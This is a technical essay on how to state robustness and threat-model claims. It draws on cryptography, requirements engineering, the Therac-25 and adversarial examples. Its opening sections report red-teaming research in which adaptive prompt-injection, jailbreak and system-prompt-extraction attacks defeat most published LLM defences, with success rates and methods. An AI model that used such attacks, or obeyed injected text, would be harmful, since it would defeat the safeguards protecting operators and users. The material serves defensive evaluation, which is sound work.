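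Nasr and colleagues considered attackers with white-box access, attackers who could see the model's outputs and numerical scores, and attackers who could see only the outputs. They allowed a large amount of computation at every level of access because they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how much computation is needed to break it. They used three kinds of automated attack and a competition with $20,000 in prizes, which more than 500 people entered.

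The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The table shows success rates for prompt injections on simulated office tasks, first with a standard fixed attack and then with an automated search that adapts to the system's responses. The success rate rose from 2% to 96% against one defence that relies on extra training, and from as little as 1% to more than 95% against two that rely on rewritten instructions.

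| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

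The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A developer who added any of these defences to that model could truthfully report an attack success rate of zero, though the defence would not have caused it. The adaptive search does show differences, since Spotlighting lowers the rate from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues expect an attacker with a larger budget to do well against GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

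The adaptive attackers were both more persistent and better informed, so the jump from near zero to 90% reflects both advantages. The results for MELON come closest to separating the two. MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless dummy task. If the model takes the same actions again, MELON raises an alarm, because those actions probably came from something the model read rather than from the user. On Llama 3.3 70B, the fixed attack succeeded 23% of the time. The adaptive search reached 76% without being told about the defence, and 95% with full knowledge of how it works. Only the attacker's knowledge changed between 76% and 95%, so most of the rise from 23% came from searching harder.

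People did better than the automated search even with little information. Contestants didn't know whether a defence was in place, but at least one of them succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios used in both the competition and the search. The search succeeded in 69% of these scenarios, and the best single contestant to attempt all 29 succeeded in 75%.

All of these attacks are of kinds the defences were built to stop, so they reveal weak tests rather than unmodelled threats. They don't show that every defence would fail. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that plan all of a model's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because the attacks could not have worked in most of their scenarios. Such systems can handle only some tasks.

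Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for cases where a paper reports higher robustness against the stronger of two attackers. The stronger attacker can do everything the weaker one can, so such a result is a sign that the testers used a poor attack.

### Capabilities

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by the inputs they can submit, which they call the action space. They distinguish five.

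| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | a given input, altered so that nobody could tell it from the original | none found |
| Content-preserving change | a given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | an illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | anything that seems ordinary to a person | a television advertisement that gives orders to a voice assistant |
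| Content-constrained input | anything that carries a certain content or does a certain job | spam, or malware that still works |
| Unconstrained input | anything at all | whatever unlocks a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

In the boxing stream example, the verdict can depend on the action space alone. A pirate wants to get the match past a program that compares uploads with the official broadcast. Viewers are on the pirate's side and will tolerate a cropped picture, a thick border or a recording of a television screen. Suppose the program recognises the match after any change too small to see, but not after cropping. It is robust against a pirate limited to invisible changes but close to useless against one who can crop, even though both have the same goal and knowledge.

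The action space that applies sometimes depends on the surroundings. An attacker who targets a voice assistant needs innocent-sounding audio only if someone is home to hear it. In an empty house, any noise that the device accepts as a command will work. Gilmer and colleagues admit that their example also requires an assistant that doesn't confirm the order aloud, since a spoken reply would reveal the attack even if the advertisement sounded innocent.

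The action spaces also differ in who chooses the starting point. In the first two, the attacker has to work with an input that someone else supplies, as the pirate has to show tonight's match. A spammer who will settle for any advertisement that gets through can start from whichever one the filter handles worst. This matters even when the permitted alterations are the same. In the earlier example of four points on a line, robust accuracy was 75% at a budget of 1.5, but only because the attacker received one of the four at random. An attacker who may choose the point takes the one nearest the boundary and succeeds every time. In the worst-case loss, the average over inputs becomes another maximum:

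$$\max_{(x,y)}\;\max_{x' :\, D(x,x') \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x'), y\big).$$

The first row of the table has no case because, in 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make an indistinguishable change and found no compelling example. Subtlety often helps attackers, who may go undetected for longer or deny the attack more easily, but an attacker whose subtle change fails can usually try an obvious one. More than fifty papers on defences had nevertheless assumed that attackers would make only small changes.

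### Budget

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n .$$

With $p$ = 0.1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success is about 1% after 10 attempts, 9.5% after 100, 63% after 1,000 and 99.3% after 5,000. A developer who tolerates a 5% risk could call this system robust against an attacker with 51 attempts, but not against one with 52. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini protected by Prompt Sandwiching. Contestants still beat every challenge because they could keep submitting.

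Real attempts are seldom independent. Repeating an input gains nothing if the program always gives the same answer, while an attacker who learns from failures does better than the formula predicts. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who learn from failures in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. Most of these researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems. They hid three secrets in a chatbot's instructions and had an automated attacker send it ten messages per round, adjusting its approach based on the replies.

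One of the defences places security rules at both the beginning and the end of the instructions. It leaked in 0.4% of messages (1 of 250) in a test of 25 rounds, and in 3.8% (about 105 of 2,770) over 277 rounds. If the true rate had been 3.8% from the start, 250 messages would have produced one leak or none in fewer than one in a thousand tests, so luck is an unlikely explanation and the attacker had evidently improved. The leaks also became more serious, with the worst rising from 0.05 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 means full disclosure.

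Deep and colleagues put five defences through these longer campaigns without a filter on the chatbot's replies. The defences' first near-complete leaks came in rounds 39, 49, 84, 247 and 277. A tester looking for such leaks would have passed all five defences after 25 rounds, two after 100 and none after 300. When the researchers combined all their defences except the reply filter, only fragments leaked in 500 rounds. Their summary that every defence relying on the model "eventually broke" is therefore too strong if a break means losing the secrets.

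Counting attempts ignores how much computation each attempt takes. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) instead measure the attacker's computation in floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. For each combination of model and attack, they plot the share of harmful requests that succeed against the average computation used, and find the amount at which half succeed.

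Measuring the computation an attack needs reveals differences that success rates don't show. Three attacks on the base version of the model Tulu 3 all reached a 100% success rate within ten steps. The attack that wraps the request in ready-made templates needed the least computation to reach 50%, about 9 trillion operations, and the one that uses the model's internals needed the most, 59 trillion. Between the smallest and largest versions of Qwen2.5 tested, the template attack's success rate fell only from 99% to 94%, but the computation needed to reach 50% nearly tripled.

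They also found that the ranking of real models changes with the attack. They compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. The attack that uses the model's internals succeeded 36% of the time against the original and 67% against the safety-trained version. An attack that needs no such access, and has a second language model rewrite the request, succeeded 98% of the time against the original and 75% against the safety-trained version. Someone who ran only the first attack would conclude that the extra training had made the model less safe. However, an attacker with access to the internals can use either method, and would choose the second against the original. The original's apparent strength against the better-informed attack is a case of hardness inversion.

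Researchers disagree about how large a budget to assume. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that attackers stop when an attack costs more than it brings in, so a defender can succeed by making attacks expensive. Nasr and colleagues accept a defence that, like a cipher, would take more computation to break than any existing technology could carry out, but they don't count a defence as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. Both positions are coherent as long as the claim states the budget, but the computing times measured so far favour the stricter one. The most computationally demanding attack in *Risk Under Pressure* took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or one to three minutes per request, which would deter few attackers. Counting operations also leaves out human effort, and the contestants in the competition collectively needed fewer queries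 than the automated search.

### Scope

Deep and colleagues got their strongest result with the reply filter, a separate program that blocks any reply containing text from the chatbot's secret instructions. Across 15,000 attacks, they recorded no leaks from systems that used it. But they counted a leak only when a reply contained an exact copy of a secret, the chatbot's name or at least seven consecutive words of the instructions. The filter checked for nearly the same text as the scoring program, so it had already blocked almost any reply that would have counted as a leak, and a result of zero was almost certain before the test began.

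The result is still useful within its scope. The filter supports the claim that no exact copy of a secret reaches the user, whatever the attacker writes, but not the claim that the attacker learns nothing about the secret. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that a reworded or encoded secret could get past both the filter and the scoring, and they did not test multi-message conversations. In their campaigns against other defences, the attacker sometimes extracted information without the model ever printing the secret.

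When developers list what is out of scope, other people learn which dangers they have to deal with themselves. Gilmer and colleagues observe that an attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. No classifier can label a sign that isn't in the picture, and wind also blows signs down, so the designers of the car's control system have to plan for missing signs anyway. If the classifier's developers list missing signs as out of scope, those designers know that the job is theirs. Otherwise, each team may assume that the other has taken care of it.

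The list also protects a claim from irrelevant objections, but the developer has to complete it before testing starts, or they could add each successful attack to it. The evidence needs a stated scope too. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) notes that a measured attack success rate estimates a model's vulnerability only to the fixed family of attacks tested. Maloyan also proves an upper limit on vulnerability, but only for localized attacks, and relies on an empirical model for the rest.

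### A complete claim

Suppose that a video platform makes this claim about the program that looks for illegal streams of boxing matches:

> Our program stops at least 95% of illegal streams within five minutes. This holds against any attacker who wants the program to miss a stream and knows its full design, code and training data, but not the random key we draw at the start of each match to decide which frames the program compares. The attacker may change the picture and sound in any way, as long as most of a panel of 20 boxing fans would still watch the result. Before the match, the attacker may upload up to 1,000 test clips and use up to $10^{18}$ floating-point operations. The claim covers only live streams on our platform. It does not cover false alarms on lawful videos, or attackers who break into our servers or bribe our staff.

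The property is that the program stops illegal streams, and the tolerance is the 5% that it may miss. The attacker's goal is untargeted, because any failure to recognize the stream is enough. Keeping the random key secret is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, since the platform replaces the key for every match and test clips uploaded beforehand cannot reveal it. The panel of fans gives testers a way to check what counts as "content-preserving".

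If a pirate stays within these limits and gets 20 of 100 streams past the program for a whole match, that is strong evidence against the claim. An attack that needs 40,000 test clips or a bribed engineer is not, because it exceeds the limits. The platform should still check how many clips a person could upload through rented accounts.

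## Systems defined by a specification

The video platform needed a panel of boxing fans because nobody can write down exactly which pictures still show the same match. For many other programs, people can write down what counts as correct. A payroll program must pay each employee the agreed salary minus tax, and a decryption program must return the original message to anyone who has the key. In a specification-defined system, a written statement like these defines correct behaviour. Developers can work out much of the system's threat model by asking what the statement assumes about the world outside the program.

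### From a requirement to an attacker

Requirements engineering is the study of how to find out and write down what software should do. Kang (2021), in *The Role of Environmental Deviations in Engineering Robust Systems*, gives its basic formula as

$$S, E \models R .$$

If the machine meets its specification $S$, and the environment satisfies the assumptions $E$, then the requirement $R$ must hold. The machine is the software and the computer that runs it. The environment is everything else that matters, including users, cables, weather and attackers. The threat model is the part of $E$ that describes hostile behaviour.

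Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, work through the example of a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo requires that nobody enters without paying and that anyone who has paid may enter. The computer that controls the turnstile can't detect entries. It receives a signal when a visitor inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. To turn the first requirement into instructions for the computer, the developer needs two facts about the turnstile, that each entry takes a separate push and that nobody can push a locked barrier. It is then enough for the computer to keep the barrier locked unless coins outnumber pushes:

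$$\text{entries} \le \text{pushes} \le \text{coins}.$$

The first inequality comes from the mechanics of the turnstile. The second comes from the program, provided the computer can lock the barrier again before the next visitor pushes. A visitor who jumps over the barrier breaks the first inequality. A visitor who inserts a metal disc that the slot accepts breaks neither, but the number of coins no longer equals the number of payments. In both cases the zoo loses money even though the software meets its specification.

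To derive a threat model, the developer first names the property, because the threats depend on it. Someone who jumps the barrier threatens the rule about paying, while someone who jams it threatens the rule about letting people in. Jackson and Zave point out that no machine can strictly guarantee entry, since a police cordon could keep out a visitor who has paid. They therefore require only that the machine itself doesn't prevent entry, which puts the person who jams the barrier out of scope.

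The next step is to mark who controls each input. Jackson and Zave assign every event to exactly one of the machine and the environment. Visitors control coins and pushes, and the machine controls the locking signals. The machine can prevent pushes by locking the barrier, but it cannot make visitors insert coins or stop them from doing so. An attacker may control anything on the environment's side, and also the locking signals if the cable is within reach.

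The developer then states what the attacker can see and do. For example, the attacker can insert any object and push at any time, but cannot climb or touch the wiring. Finally, the developer proves the property for all behaviour that fits this description, or tests it on as much of that behaviour as possible. If the slot rejects every false coin, the two inequalities prove the property, because they hold for any sequence of coins and pushes.

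Kang suggests a technique from safety engineering for finding assumptions that the developer has overlooked. Analysts take each statement about the environment and apply guide words such as MORE or NOT. For example, if a network is assumed to deliver messages in 50 milliseconds on average, MORE leads analysts to consider a slow network, and NOT leads them to consider a lost message. If the statement is "visitors push the barrier before they enter", NOT leads them to consider a visitor who jumps over the barrier.

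### The one-time pad

The one-time pad is a cipher whose security proof fits in a paragraph. The sender and the recipient share a key, a secret string of random bits as long as the message, and use it only once. The sender combines the message $m$ with the key $k$ by exclusive or, written $\oplus$, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. The result is the ciphertext $c$. Applying the same key again restores the message:

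$$c = m \oplus k, \qquad c \oplus k = m .$$

Suppose that a customer sends a bank the message "PAY 100", which takes up 56 bits in the usual encoding. The property is secrecy, and the attacker can read the ciphertext and has unlimited computing power. For any ciphertext and any 56-bit message, exactly one key turns one into the other. All keys are equally likely, so seeing the ciphertext doesn't change the probability of any message:

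$$\Pr[M = m \mid C = c] = \Pr[M = m].$$

An attacker who tries all $2^{56}$ keys will produce every possible seven-character text once, including "PAY 900" and "RUN NOW", but cannot tell which one the customer sent.

Now suppose the attacker can also alter the ciphertext on its way to the bank. The codes for the digits 1 and 9 differ in one bit, and flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted message. The table shows this for the fifth character of "PAY 100", with an arbitrary key.

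| | As sent | As altered |
|---|---|---|
| Character before encryption | 00110001 (the digit 1) | |
| Key | 10100110 | 10100110 |
| Ciphertext | 10010111 | 10011111 |
| Character the bank decrypts | 00110001 (the digit 1) | 00111001 (the digit 9) |

The bank reads "PAY 900", although the attacker never learned the key. The attacker doesn't need to know the amount, only that the fifth character is a digit and probably a low one. The same flip turns 0 into 8, but it turns 2 through 7 into punctuation marks, which the bank would presumably reject.

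The proof of secrecy is still correct. The attack violates a different property, integrity, which means that the bank receives what the customer sent. Both properties depend on what the attacker can do:

| The attacker can | Secrecy | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| read the ciphertext | holds | holds |
| read and alter it | holds | fails |
| read and alter it, and see what the bank decrypts | fails | fails |

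In the last row, the attacker flips a bit, sees "PAY 900" at the bank, and flips the bit back to get the original message.

Kang writes $E'$ for an environment that has departed from the original assumptions. If $S$ no longer guarantees $R$ in $E'$, the developer looks for a revised machine $S'$ that does. For the pad, the customer can add a tag to each message. Let $p$ be a prime number larger than $2^{56}$, and let $a$ and $b$ be two more secret numbers below $p$, drawn at random for each message. Reading the ciphertext as a number, the customer computes

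$$t = a c + b \pmod p$$

and sends $t$ along with $c$. The bank repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the result differs. An attacker who replaces $c$ with another ciphertext has to guess the tag that goes with it. Each of the $p$ possible tags fits exactly one pair of secret numbers that is consistent with what the attacker has seen, so a guess succeeds with probability $1/p$, less than one in $7 \times 10^{16}$, whatever the attacker's computing power. The attacker can still stop the message from arriving, since neither secrecy nor integrity covers availability.

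### Attackers in cryptographic definitions

Most ciphers use one short key for many messages, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could try every key. Cryptographers therefore assume the attacker can do only a feasible amount of computation. They define security as a game whose rules set the attacker's other powers.

In the chosen-plaintext game, the attacker may have any messages encrypted under the secret key. At some point the attacker submits two messages of equal length, $m_0$ and $m_1$. A referee picks one of them by a fair coin toss and returns its encryption, called the challenge. The attacker may request more encryptions and must then guess which message the referee picked. The attacker's advantage is the distance from blind guessing:

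$$\text{advantage} = \left|\Pr[\text{correct guess}] - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| .$$

A cipher is secure in this sense if every feasible attacker's advantage is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in the key length. A cipher that always encrypts the same message in the same way is insecure, since the attacker can ask for the encryption of $m_0$ and compare it with the challenge. A one-time pad with a reused key is even less secure, because the attacker can ask for the encryption of an all-zero message and receive the key itself.

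In the chosen-ciphertext game, the attacker can also request the decryption of any ciphertext except the challenge. This models an attacker who can see how a bank's computer reacts to altered messages. The attacker can win this game against the plain pad even if its key encrypts only one message, by flipping one bit of the challenge and requesting the decryption of the result.

The rules of the games also set the scope of the security claim. The attacker can't have the challenge itself decrypted, because then no cipher could be secure. The two messages must have equal length because ciphers generally don't hide message length. A company that encrypts only the answers "yes" and "no" could therefore reveal every answer even if its cipher is secure under both definitions.

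Both games limit the attacker's access and computing power but make no assumption about strategy, so a proof covers any method within those limits, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Ganesh, Banescu and Ochoa (2015), in *The Meaning of Attack-Resistant Systems*, tried to define security the same way for programs with exploitable bugs. One defence they analyse encodes a program's instructions with a random key and decodes each one just before the processor runs it. If an attacker without the key injects instructions, decoding scrambles them. On a processor with 32-bit instructions, fewer than $2^7$ of which are valid, an injected instruction decodes to a valid one with probability at most $2^{7}/2^{32} = 2^{-25}$, or about one in 34 million.

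However, Ganesh and colleagues have to make an assumption about the attacker's technique, in this case that the attacker injects code. They consider it practically impossible to show that a defence works if the technique is completely unknown, because attackers have repeatedly found ways around a defence's assumptions. A few rules can describe all access to a cipher, because it exchanges only messages and ciphertexts with the outside world, but nobody has a comparable list of the ways a large program can go wrong.

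Protocols, in which several parties exchange messages, need a different simplification. In 1983, Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described an attacker who controls the whole network. The Dolev–Yao attacker can read, block and redirect every message, take messages apart, and build new ones from any pieces and keys obtained so far. In this model, nobody can decrypt or create an encrypted message without the key. To check a protocol, an analyst works out whether the attacker could use these moves to learn a secret or make someone accept a false message. For example, if a customer uses the same key for every payment, the attacker can record one encrypted "PAY 100" and send it again, and the bank may pay twice.

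The Dolev–Yao attacker controls the whole network but can't flip a bit inside a ciphertext. An analyst who modelled the pad as a sealed box would conclude that nobody without the key could make the bank read "PAY 900". The analyst can add a rule for flipping bits, but has to know that the cipher allows it. Attacks found in the model therefore tend to be more conclusive than proofs in it, because the attacks work however strong the cipher is, while the proofs assume that the real cipher behaves like a sealed box. Assumptions about honest users can fail too. Kang gives the example of OAuth, a protocol that lets one website act for a user on another. Many implementations were vulnerable partly because they assumed that the user's browser would share a secret token only with trusted parties.

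### Computing what a system tolerates

The methods so far start with an attacker and check whether the property still holds. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) instead starts with a system, a property and a model of normal use, and computes how far the environment can depart from normal use before the property fails.

They model the environment as a finite set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A deviation is a set of extra transitions, such as a nurse pressing a key at a moment when the instructions say to wait. The system tolerates a deviation if the property still holds when all its transitions are added. The program returns every maximal tolerated deviation, meaning one that is not part of a larger tolerated deviation.

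The main case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients fatal overdoses. The nurse types "x" for X-rays or "e" for electrons, presses "enter", waits for the message "beam ready" and presses "b" to fire. The X-ray beam is so strong that a part called the flattener must be in place whenever the machine fires it. A standard check confirms that the flattener is always in place for X-rays if the nurse follows the procedure. The older Therac-20, which has a hardware lock that blocks the beam until the flattener is in place, passes the same check.

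If a nurse types "e", goes back with the "up" key and types "x" instead, the Therac-20 remains safe, but the Therac-25 can fire before the flattener has moved into place. The Therac-20 also tolerates every deviation that the Therac-25 tolerates, so the older machine is strictly more robust with respect to this property. When Meira-Góes and colleagues changed the model of the Therac-25 so that it ignores the keyboard until the flattener is in place, the two machines were equally robust.

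Nobody had to tell the program in advance that a nurse might correct a typing error. Checking every deviation one by one would have been impractical, since a model with five states and nine actions allows $5 \times 9 \times 5 = 225$ transitions, and so more than $10^{60}$ sets of extra transitions. Instead, the program works out which transitions must be forbidden to keep the system safe, which took about five seconds for the Therac-25.

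Publishing the tolerated deviations lets users compare them with their own surroundings, but it does not remove the need for a threat model, because the developer still has to choose the property, the states and the actions. Meira-Góes and colleagues also model a voting machine and a corrupt official. If a voter leaves without confirming the vote, the official can enter the booth and use the machine to go back and change it, as happened in an election fraud in the United States. The program finds this weakness because the model includes an official who can press the machine's buttons. It could not find an attack in which the official replaces the machine's memory chip, because no combination of the modelled actions amounts to that. Developers can also exclude deviations they consider impossible or uninteresting. In the Therac study, for example, the researchers assumed that the nurse fires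 the beam at most once.

There may also be no single largest tolerated deviation. For example, the one-line program $p := u \times s$ leaks its secret only to an attacker who can both read $p$ and overwrite $u$. If those are the only two abilities considered, each one alone is a maximal tolerated deviation. Someone still has to find out whether the real environment allows the first, the second, or both.

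For systems that move through physical space, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, define robustness as the largest range of conditions under which a controller meets its specification. They consider this range intractable to compute, so they search an estimated range for the smallest change that causes a failure. In one example, a controller balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart with a force of 10 newtons, and the pole falls if the actual force is 20 newtons. They look for small changes because these are more likely to occur in practice. That is reasonable for worn parts and modelling errors, but not for an attacker, who may find a large change as easy to make as a small one.

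### Meyer's distinction

The software engineer Bertrand Meyer uses "robustness" in a way that seems to conflict with all of this. His textbook *Object-Oriented Software Construction* (second edition, 1997; *OOSC2*) defines correctness as performing the tasks set out in the specification. Robustness concerns what happens in cases the specification does not cover. Meyer's *Dependable Software* (2006) divides those cases between robustness, the ability to prevent damage when people misuse the system by mistake, and security, the ability to prevent damage from hostile misuse.

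On this view, a system that withstands a listed set of threats is correct rather than robust, because its designers planned for those threats. Meyer accepts that wrong input becomes a normal case once the designers widen the specification to cover it, because "normal" means only that they planned for it. *Guided Object-Oriented Development* (2024) teaches programmers to widen the specification by writing an additional one for each kind of wrong input and deriving tests from it.

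Other researchers write malicious users into the specification. *Holistic Specifications for Robust Programs* (2020) argues that each program needs its own statement of what robustness means, since one program may need to protect private data and another to stop users from consuming each other's resources. In *Necessity Specifications for Robustness*, Mackay, Drossopoulou and colleagues (2022) developed a language for stating what must happen before something else can, such as that someone must give the password before money leaves an account. Such rules also cover combinations of operations, which matters because requiring a password for withdrawals is of little use if another function lets anyone replace the password.

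The disagreement is therefore mostly about which cases the word "robustness" should cover. But Meyer is right that every specification leaves some cases out, and that a system should still avoid catastrophe in them, for instance by shutting down cleanly. Developers can state this as a weaker requirement $R_0$ that must hold in a wider range of environments $E_0$:

$$S, E \models R \quad\text{and}\quad S, E_0 \models R_0 .$$

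For the turnstile, $R_0$ might be that the barrier never traps anyone, even if the sensors send nonsense. *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (2012) describes a tool that builds systems to a general requirement of this type. A system counts as robust if a finite number of violated assumptions causes only a finite number of failures. The developer doesn't have to predict when or how often violations will occur, but the requirement doesn't protect against an attacker who never stops violating the assumptions.

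### What the specification leaves open

Once $R$ is precise, two people watching the same Therac-25 treatment will agree on whether the machine has failed. Firing X-rays without the flattener is a failure whether a nurse, a software bug or a saboteur caused it. The same holds for every case the requirement covers, including inputs nobody has tried. A precise requirement can still be wrong. Meyer notes that people can check code against a design and a design against a specification, but that these checks have to stop somewhere, so nobody can certify that the requirements are free of mistakes.

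The requirement doesn't determine which environment to assume. Jackson and Zave keep wishes and facts in separate documents for this reason. A zoo's owner may decide that nobody should enter without paying, but whether visitors can jump the barrier is a fact about the barrier and the visitors.

Developers also have to decide which deviations are worth handling. Kang argues that no practical system will withstand all of them, since each protection adds cost and complexity. A self-driving car should cope with a broken sensor, but it can't realistically be expected to cope with another driver determined to hit it. The requirement "avoid collisions" applies to both cases, so developers also need to know how likely each event is and what protection would cost.

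## Systems defined by a data distribution

A written requirement settles whether a Therac-25 treatment went wrong, but nobody has written a comparable one for recognising cats. The developer of a cat classifier collects photographs, asks people to label them and trains a program to reproduce the labels. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from the aviation, rail and car industries, identifies this as a basic difference from classical software, because data rather than instructions determine what a learned component does. In a distribution-defined system, examples drawn from some source of data also determine what the component should do.

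A dataset shows the right answer only for the kinds of input it has many examples of. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, contains only centred, upright digits in nearly pure black and white. Two programs could agree on every digit in the collection, and on any number of further digits prepared the same way, yet disagree about a grey 5 drawn over a faded 3. The data don't show which program is right. People often can tell, and *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) represents their judgement by a labelling oracle $\mathcal{O}$, a function that assigns every possible image its true class, or a special value if the image shows none. A developer can consult the oracle by asking people about one image at a time, but not about the billions of altered images an attacker might try.

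The turnstile's threat model only had to describe what visitors can do, because the zoo's requirement already defined the right outcome for every sequence of coins and pushes. A threat model for a learned classifier has to state both which inputs the attacker can submit and the right answer for each.

### From a test image to a perturbation set

Researchers usually do both jobs in one step. They take a test image $x$ with a known label $y$ and choose a distance $D$ and a limit $\epsilon$. They assume that every image within the limit still belongs to class $y$, and then require the classifier to answer $y$ for all of them:

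$$\text{assumed: } D(x,x') \le \epsilon \Rightarrow \mathcal{O}(x') = y, \qquad \text{required: } D(x,x') \le \epsilon \Rightarrow f(x') = y .$$

The first statement is the label-preservation assumption. The worst-case loss also depends on it, because the loss compares the classifier's output on $x'$ with the label of the original image. A constant answer is correct if the assumption holds, but if it fails, the test penalises a classifier for correctly changing its answer. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes robust accuracy as a measure of stability rather than correctness.

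Researchers often use the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ distances as well as the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ distances described earlier. The table shows how each of the four measures the change when an attacker raises one value of a four-value image by 0.3 and lowers another by 0.4.

| Distance | What it measures | Size of the example change |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | the largest change to any single value | 0.4 |
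| $\ell_2$ | the straight-line length of the whole change | 0.5 |
| $\ell_1$ | the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs | 0.7 |
| $\ell_0$ | the number of values changed | 2 |

The best-known limit is an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each image measures 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image consists of 3,072 numbers. A computer stores each as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to lie between 0 and 1. A limit of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker raise or lower every colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps, or about 3% of the range.

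This limit and the usual $\ell_2$ limit for the same images, 0.5, each allow some changes that the other forbids. This limit lets the attacker move every value by 8 steps, which makes a change of $\ell_2$ length 1.74, while the $\ell_2$ limit lets the attacker move a single value by 127 steps.

The distance also determines which weaknesses an attacker can exploit. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 values by either 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results and decides by the sign of the total. If the attacker shifts every value by 8/255 in the direction that pushes the total toward the wrong sign, the total moves by 0.96. Shifts of the same size in random directions would typically move it by about 0.02. Under the $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, an attacker can move the total by at most 0.28, and an attacker who may change only one value can move it by at most 0.01. *From Approximation to Emergence*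 explains that a model that relies on many weak features is vulnerable to $\ell_\infty$ changes because they can shift all those features at once.

Sometimes designers can prove that the classifier's answer stays constant within the limit. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes networks with a known bound on how strongly they amplify changes to their input. Suppose the winning class leads the runner-up by 3 points, and a change to the image can reduce that lead by at most 2 points per unit of length. Then no change shorter than 1.5 units can alter the answer, whatever method the attacker uses. The proof does not cover the label-preservation assumption, so the constant answer could still be wrong.

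### Where the assumption fails

Some harmless changes are very large by these measures. Muthukumar and colleagues show three altered versions of a photograph of a rose hip: one with added noise, one with motion blur and one with different colour saturation. Each version changes at least one colour value by 240/255, nearly the full range, yet people still see a rose hip. A fourth change of the same $\ell_\infty$ size changes the picture's class, so no $\ell_\infty$ limit can include the first three changes and exclude the fourth. Vision researchers call such harmless changes nuisances, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) concludes that norm-bounded changes cannot model them.

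The assumption also fails in the opposite direction, when a small change alters the true class. Tramèr and colleagues replace a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change of $\ell_2$ length 19. Random noise of the same length is invisible when spread over the whole picture. A classifier whose output stays constant for every change up to that length will still label the edited photograph "goldfinch".

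In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues call this fault excessive invariance, in contrast to the excessive sensitivity that ordinary adversarial examples exploit. They built a network that can also run backwards, from its internal variables to an image. Only some of those variables affect the network's answer. The researchers combined these variables from one photograph with the rest from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. They also searched for such images on a conventional network and found them.

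Those changes had no size limit. Tramèr and colleagues tested whether changes within the limits that defenders use can also alter an image's label. For each of 100 MNIST digits, a program looked for the closest digit of another class, after small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

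With an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.4, the program changed the class of 37% of its digits, and the researcher working by hand changed the class of 88%. This limit is large for black-and-white images, since black can rise to 0.4 and white can fall to 0.6. At 0.5, an attacker could turn every digit into the same uniform grey.

One defence came with a proof that it keeps at least 87% accuracy on the test digits under any change up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63%. On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof has no mathematical error, but it shows only that the answers stay the same, and people no longer consider the old answer correct for many of these images.

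*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that training for norm-bounded robustness makes this fault worse. Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern. On the images whose class had changed at the 0.4 limit, an undefended network's labels matched people's 51% of the time, while those of five defended networks matched between 8% and 27% of the time. Three of the five had never been claimed to be robust to changes of that kind and size, so the results don't refute any claim about those three, but they do suggest that the training has a drawback.

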